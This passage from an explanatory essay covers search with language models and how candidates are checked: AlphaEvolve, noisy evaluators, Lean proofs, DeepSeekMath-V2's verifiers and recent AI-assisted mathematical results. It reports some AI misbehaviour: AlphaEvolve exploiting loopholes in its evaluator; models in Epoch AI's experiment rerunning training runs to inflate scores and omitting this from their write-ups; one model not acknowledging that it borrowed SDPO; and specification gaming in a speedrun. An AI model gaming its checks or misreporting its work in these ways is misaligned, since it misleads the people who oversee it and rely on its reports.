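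- **Training Gemini.** A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve could change only how the work was divided, not the mathematics.
- **Running transformers.** AlphaEvolve sped up an attention routine by 32%. The evaluator compared its output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.
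- **Designing chips.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit. Engineers confirmed the change, although other design software later caught the same inefficiency independently.

The scores for job assignment came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. In LeCun's terms, the simulator is a world model. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent data that the search hadn't used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. Search with a language model can therefore work outside pure mathematics if someone supplies a program that predicts outcomes accurately. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope.

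### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reports a broader test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. The system matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Adam Zsolt Wagner, one of the researchers behind AlphaEvolve, and the mathematician Terence Tao are two of the paper's four authors.

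One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side come back in at the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that works for many values of p. It found one that gives sets of at most

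$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3+\tfrac{7}{8}p^2-\tfrac{1}{8}$$

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The two largest terms match the earlier record, so the improvement is only in the smaller ones. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that the formula is right, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify.

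The evaluator could measure the sets only for particular values of p, and the proof showed that the construction works for all the others. For most such problems, AlphaEvolve can also establish a bound in only one direction. A set of 53 points shows that 53 is enough, but failing to find a smaller set doesn't show that 52 is impossible.

AlphaEvolve failed to match published results on some problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that it works best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements lead towards a good solution. One problem was to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. If the score is the number of touching cylinders, an arrangement where the cylinders almost touch scores no higher than one where they are far apart. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better.

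Human advice also made a large difference. On one problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched that size. Experts on a problem always got much better results than other users. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics", where the difficulty is finding the right combination of standard ideas. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

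They also say that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, since correcting an evaluator may take much longer than writing the first version.

### Proposals that exploit the evaluator

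Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. For instance, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a simple evaluator checks it only at certain points.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. If negative values help the score, a search will tend towards functions like this one. More checkpoints would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. A mathematical bound on how far the function can fall between checkpoints would solve the problem.

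Weak tests for programming problems also let wrong programs through, but a graded score can make this worse. A wrong program that passed the tests had no effect on the next program AlphaCode wrote. In an evolutionary search, a program that exploits a small flaw in the scoring gets a higher score, becomes a parent and passes the exploit on to programs that may take it further. Georgiev and colleagues also saw this when the evaluator relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

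### Comparisons with simpler sampling

Evolutionary search is more complicated than drawing many programs and keeping the best, but Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did worse without it. When they turned evolution off and gave the model the same starting program every time, results fell on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping).

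Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first, independent sampling, is best-of-N sampling applied to programs. The second, sequential sampling, works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round, regardless of score. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

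The table shows results for five of the problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's own results for reference, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
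| Points that form no small triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Both finished sooner than ShinkaEvolve. But none of the $20 runs came near AlphaEvolve's result for touching spheres, one of the two problems where Novikov and colleagues had found that evolution helped. The experiments don't show whether AlphaEvolve's lead there came from its method, its budget or the advice it got. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences may be due to chance.

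Reformulating the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. All the methods had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and make optimisation easier. All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

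Other designs may still do better. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, beat ShinkaEvolve and a second competitor on six of nine problems with the same budget. Some newer methods, such as TTT-Discover, also train the model on the problem during the search, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves the model's weights unchanged. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) extends evolutionary search to tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without certain patterns. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product on Google Cloud.

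### Scores that contain noise

A given packing of circles gets the same score every time, but many other scores vary between measurements. When they do, a search tends to pick candidates that scored well by chance.

Gideoni and colleagues examined this with scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. The search methods had to design scaffolds for AIME problems, using about 100 answers to score each one. Suppose 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 40%, and each one answers 90 independent questions. The typical error in a score is then about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will score about 52% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

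In the experiments too, the scaffolds that the search methods selected on the 2024 AIME lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 AIME, while majority voting lost about 5%. Every scaffold selected this way did worse on the 2025 problems than majority voting, which needed no search. Retesting only the most promising 20% more thoroughly fixed much of this problem and took about half as much testing as evaluating every scaffold thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing scores, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

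### Inventing a training method

Each of those scaffolds cost between $1 and $10 to evaluate. Testing a new way to train a language model costs far more, because every trial is a training run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether models can invent such a method.

Epoch AI compared the models with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed it because ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses only one number per attempt, even when there is also an error message explaining what went wrong. SDPO runs the model over its attempt again with the message in context, then trains the model to move its original predictions towards the ones it makes with the message.

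OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of processor time, but had no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and write up the results.

Counted generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, and counting only legitimate improvements, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

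Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted them from its own.

A slow, noisy check limits how many ideas a search can test. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours of processor time, so that 3,000 hours allow 30 runs, and results vary by about one point from run to run. To detect a real improvement of one point with reasonable confidence, a researcher needs about eight runs with the new method and eight with the baseline. The 30 runs are then enough to test two ideas against the same baseline runs. Someone who runs the baseline eight times and reports only the best result will see an "improvement" of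 about 1.4 points on average. By contrast, AlphaEvolve could try thousands of programs on a mathematical problem and get an exact score for each.

Noise and the cost of each trial probably don't explain the whole result, because newer models did better but still fell short even when they had access to the main idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Claude Fable 5 the paper itself, and it still didn't match the original result. Since these models didn't need to search for the main idea, part of the difficulty must be getting it to work. Repeating the experiment with a much larger budget would help show how much of the remaining difficulty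 is due to the cost of each trial.

When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models without internet access try to speed up the training of another model, none of their runs produced a fundamentally new method either, although some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that was cheaper to run, in which models tried to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single processor. Claude Fable 5 set a record, but it also exploited gaps in the rules.

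## Mathematical proofs, with and without a proof-checking program

AlphaEvolve's formula for Kakeya sets still needed a proof. Searching for proofs differs from searching for better constructions because a proof with one wrong step proves nothing and has no score to improve. But checking a finished proof requires no data from the outside world. A program can check it if it is written in a formal language; otherwise a mathematician or another language model has to read it.

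LeCun counts proofs among the outputs that one can run and check, but this is true only of formal proofs. Since 2025, language models have also found important proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether search in token space depends on an exact check.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A complete theorem, with its proof, can take two lines:

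```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exact ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2k. The second line proves it by choosing n as k and leaving the claim n + n = 2n to omega, a built-in arithmetic procedure. If the second line used n + 1 instead, omega would have to prove n + n = 2(n + 1), which is false, and Lean would report an error.

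Commands such as omega are tactics. Some tactics are long programs that may contain bugs, but nobody has to trust them. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, Lean converts the tactics into a fully explicit proof, which a separate program called the kernel checks. A language model can guess tactics freely, because the kernel won't accept an incorrect proof.

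This makes Lean a sound verifier as long as its kernel has no exploitable bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few were found for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent do so without being told to. The usual precaution is to check the same proof with several independent programs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent.

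No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. An obvious way to write it in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. This version compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

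Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a to be both positive and equal to zero, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears only that the code passed Lean could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

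### AlphaProof: tree search over proof steps

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave the details in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in *Nature* the following year. The system works in four stages:

1. **Translation.** A version of Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation does little harm here, since it still gives the system something to prove or disprove.
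2. **Search.** A neural network looks at what remains to be proved and suggests tactics. Lean runs each one and returns either an error or a list of the remaining goals. The search explores the resulting tree and spends more time on the branches that the network rates as promising.
3. **Learning.** When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it and suggests better steps next time.
4. **Practice on variants.** For a hard problem, the system generates many related ones, such as special cases and generalisations. It trains on those it can solve and then returns to the original.

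One tactic can produce several goals. For example, to prove by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, the system has to prove that the formula holds for the first number and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Lean keeps these goals separate, so a failed attempt at one doesn't undo a proof of the other.

DeepSeek's tree search failed on ordinary text because there were too many possible continuations and unfinished reasoning was hard to rate. The proof-checking program Lean eases both problems. It rejects an illegal step immediately, and after a legal one it lists exactly what is left to prove. A legal step can still lead to a dead end, as in the Game of 24, so the search still depends on the network's ratings.

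At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean for them, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

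With a sound verifier, coverage is the same as success, because Lean will identify a correct proof no matter how many wrong ones are generated with it. This helps small systems too. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open system that proved 50.8% of the test problems in the Lean competition-problem collection MiniF2F within 16 attempts each. The system used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Its search also detects when it has returned to an earlier state, which DeepSeek-R1 and similar models often fail to do in their own text.

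In AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, general language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that the system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They worked from the same problem statements as the contestants, under the same time limit, and wrote their proofs in English, without Lean. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

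Neither company gave much detail about how it trained its model. Google said that Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. This is a form of search, but Deep Think had no formal checker for selecting among the solutions.

In November 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method meant to address a weakness in rewarding models for correct final answers, as the company had done with R1. A correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. Models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them to be valid.

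The researchers therefore trained a verifier to check proofs. It lists any issues it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs that an earlier model had written for problems from a pool of 17,503. If the mathematicians gave a proof a score of s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

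Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 gets full marks even if the error it describes doesn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

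### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

The model that wrote the proofs was at first a poor judge of its own work. When it had to write a proof and judge it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed this by rewarding honest self-assessment. After each proof, the model had to assess its own work by the verifier's rules. Its reward, if the format was right, was

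$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where R_Y = s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows what this gives if m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model does better by admitting a flaw in its proof that it can't repair. It does better still by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes, which is what the researchers wanted.

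As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human graders with many runs of the verifier. If several runs supported the same low score and the meta-verifier agreed, the proof got that score. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. This saves experts much time, and in spot checks the scores agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, the process labels proofs with that error as correct and trains the next verifier to accept them.

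For the hardest problems, the finished model ran a search that resembles AlphaEvolve's:

1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring those that found problems.
3. It writes a new proof from each pair, 512 in all, and adds them to the pool.
4. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

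Mathematicians then marked the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. The human contestants had six hours and could not write thousands of drafts, as the model could.

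Some of the paper's other comparisons are less convincing. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

### How often a flawed proof gets through

The evidence on how often the finished system accepts a flawed proof is only indirect. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 competition problems, and all 20 proofs passed all 64 checks. On the other four, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. That is a good record, but even if the system had accepted 20 proofs and all were correct, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%.

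Repeating a check 64 times makes a flaw much less likely to escape if the checks fail independently. If a single check has a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 1 in 850. But the search can produce up to 8,192 revised proofs (512 in each of 16 rounds), and it stops at the first one that passes. The table shows the risk of accepting a flawed proof if every proof has a flaw and all the checks are independent.

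| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Chance that one flawed proof passes 64 checks | Chance that at least one of 8,192 passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.5% |
| 15% | 1 in 33,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 1 in 850 | over 99.9% |

A small difference in the verifier's quality thus decides whether a long search is nearly safe or nearly certain to return a wrong proof. In practice the checks are not independent, because the same model does all of them. If it consistently overlooks one kind of error, a thousand checks are no better than one at catching it. The revisions make this worse, since they remove only the errors the verifier can detect.

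OpenAI's October release gives a rough error rate at a larger scale. OpenAI warned in the release notes, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". About 55% of the 722 papers, or roughly 400, had no Lean code. According to Xena, three of these had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but it is only a lower bound on the error rate, because few mathematicians can have read 400 research papers closely in a month. Xena mentions no retractions among the papers with Lean code.

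### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair belongs to two points. A spacing of 1/5 gives about 6n pairs, because such a point then has 12 partners at distance 1. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

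By choosing the spacing well, one can get as many as

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

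The model replaced the grid with structures from algebraic number theory that have many more symmetries. Specialists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane. The gain is too small to detect at any practical size, since n^0.014 only reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10²¹. A system like AlphaEvolve, scoring arrangements of a few hundred points, would probably never have found this construction.

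According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given outside software to search through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős problems, and on this one the model produced a proof, which outside mathematicians checked. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether Lean or anything else outside the chain of thought had helped, he answered that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

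In June, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided a newer model to a complete Lean version of the proof, which provided an exact check. The original argument was therefore right, and the earlier model had found it without such a check on its steps.

It is less clear how much selection people did. If OpenAI's researchers had to read and discard many wrong proofs to find this one, they were acting as the verifier. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation, but it didn't state in its announcement how many of the other Erdős problems the model failed to solve.

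A sober article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) says the model used strategies that mathematicians had already written about. Its contribution was to suppose that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known methods until one produced a counterexample. The article adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. The process it describes is close to search.

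### Two problems in optimisation

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems.

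On 24 November the company released solutions to two problems about linear programming. Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities under linear limits. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from a fixed supply of materials. The limits define a many-sided shape in a space with one dimension per quantity. If the shape has corners and a best solution exists, at least one corner is a best solution.

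The simplex method, from the 1940s, walks from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The number of steps it must take depends on how many edges apart the corners can be. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that this distance is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010, but the distances in the counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. The remaining question was whether the distance is always within some polynomial in the two numbers.

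OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). For any polynomial bound, there is a shape with two corners whose shortest connecting walk along the edges is longer than that bound, so no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast from every starting corner.

The other result shows that linear programming nevertheless has a fast algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Earlier polynomial-time methods also needed more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits.

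The Hirsch proof passed Lean's check. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes the proofs in the batch as machine-checked, but adds that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the amount of computation or how much its researchers steered the model. These results are strong evidence of what such systems can achieve, but they can't show how the model searched, including whether it tried thousands of approaches that failed and whether it used Lean along the way or only at the end.

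### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is less than about 550, and it gives similar limits for all larger numbers. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of the zeros lie on the line, so more numerical tests would hardly have helped the search for a proof.

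Anthropic gave Claude the Riemann hypothesis to work on in the summer of 2026. Claude failed to solve it, but raised the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge and Claude then worked on the hypothesis from early October until Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

More is public about this collaboration than about OpenAI's results, mainly because Alpöge has described it. He chose the direction, by analogy with a simpler setting in which he and Claude had combined two quite different ideas. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including steps that surprised him, in areas he says he has not mastered. They also wrote the Lean version together. They searched jointly, with Alpöge judging which approaches were promising, although Claude did more and more of the work towards the end.

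Alpöge released only the Lean code, because the text in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof therefore depended on Lean from the day it appeared. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within about a day:

- **The statement.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had reviewed it carefully.
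- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof.** Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche. They worked from an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and results, and an independently written kernel found no errors in any of them. Without a checker, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave about 1,500 mistakes in a structure of that size, whereas a checker rejects a failed step so that it can be tried again. MAKER avoided accumulated errors in the Tower of Hanoi by voting on each move, and Lean avoids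 them here by checking each step exactly.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. All six kernels accepted it. When a proof can be checked exactly, a model can make drastic changes to it, because Lean will detect any step they break.

People still can't follow the whole argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but as of late November it didn't prove thirteen of the statements it relied on, so readers had to take those from the Lean code.

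### Does the search need an exact check?

DeepSeekMath-V2 improved its proofs in ordinary language over many rounds, judging them only by its own assessments. This contradicts the strict form of LeCun's claim, which predicts that generating many candidates helps only where an exact check can sort them. GPT-4, by contrast, had done worse in the Game of 24 when it criticised its own answers. Training accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek used mathematicians' scores to train its verifier to recognise flaws, and rewarded honest self-assessment to train its generator to look for them. The model needed reliable judgements to learn from, but it did not need a proof-checking program during training or afterwards.

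In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati offers an explanation more favorable to LeCun's view. He argues that developers get a clear training signal because a proof is either correct or not, and that a model can absorb enough examples of valid steps to produce a plausible argument for something else to verify. This explanation fits the Hirsch and Riemann proofs well, but it fits the unit distance proof less well, because the model's argument was already correct when the mathematicians received it and connected two fields in a way experts had not anticipated. Retrieval could have supplied each of the tools, but they still had to be combined.

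A weaker version of LeCun's claim still holds. A written proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, and competent readers with enough time nearly always come to agree. The search seems to require text whose correctness can be judged from the text alone, whether or not a program can read it, and few other kinds of writing have this property.

An exact check becomes more important as the search grows. A few mathematicians could read the unit distance proof, but nobody could have read 17 million lines. Each extra round of candidates also raises the risk that a wrong proof will pass DeepSeek's 64 fallible checks.

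Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, places the limit of these methods nearly where LeCun does and is alarmed by it. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that applying them to AI research is harder than it sounds, because tests of new training methods are slow and noisy, while Lean checks most single steps in seconds and gives the same result every time.

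## Writing, forecasting and professional work: when no exact check exists

Unlike two mathematicians checking a proof, two good editors may never agree about an essay, and a doctor may not learn for months whether advice helped. Most paid work is more like writing an essay than proving a theorem. A developer who uses search to improve essays or advice has to rely on a check that is sometimes wrong, and the results depend heavily on what kinds of errors it makes.

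### Substitutes for an exact check

A common substitute is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. People compare many pairs of answers, and the network learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of their preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of one point means that about 73% of people would prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human work. But it learns from people's choices, which partly reflect how an answer looks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who compared the answers.

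A developer can also ask an ordinary language model to judge answers, for example by rating each one from 1 to 10. A rubric narrows the judge's task by listing specific things that a good answer to the question should contain or avoid. Some verifiers, such as the one DeepSeekMath-V2 used for proofs, write out their reasoning before giving a score, so a person can check any objections they raise.

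Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable judges favoured their own output as much as the others did, and sometimes more. This bias may do little harm when a model chooses among its own drafts, since it favours all of them equally, but it matters more when someone else wrote one of the candidates.

### How much a noisy judge helps

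Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution, so the average answer has quality 0 and about one in 44 has quality above 2. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The model writes 100 answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), and the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that height reflects quality, and the rest is error in the answer's favour. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

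$$\frac{2.5\sqrt{1+s^2}}{1+s^2}=\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With a perfect judge, the winning answer's expected quality is 2.5. If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality does (s = 1), the expected quality falls to about 1.8, but the winner's expected score is about 3.5. The judge therefore overrates the winner by a factor of two, even though its errors average zero over all the answers. To reach 2.5 with this judge, the model would have to write about 3,000 answers.

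Even a poor judge helps here. With s = 3, the winner still has an expected quality of 0.8, better than nearly four out of five answers. In this model the gain shrinks as the check gets worse, as LeCun's position implies, but it doesn't disappear, and more candidates always help.

That last conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are still uncommon but occur far more often than in a normal one. Suppose a second judge is exactly right about 99% of answers, but the other 1% contain something that fools it, perhaps a confident reference to a study that doesn't exist. Each of these answers gets a large bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonuses vary widely, but even the smallest is larger than any real difference in quality between answers.

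| Candidates | Quality of the winner, normal errors (s = 1) | Chance that no candidate fools the second judge | Quality of the winner, second judge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.09 | 90% | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 78% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 300 | 2.03 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

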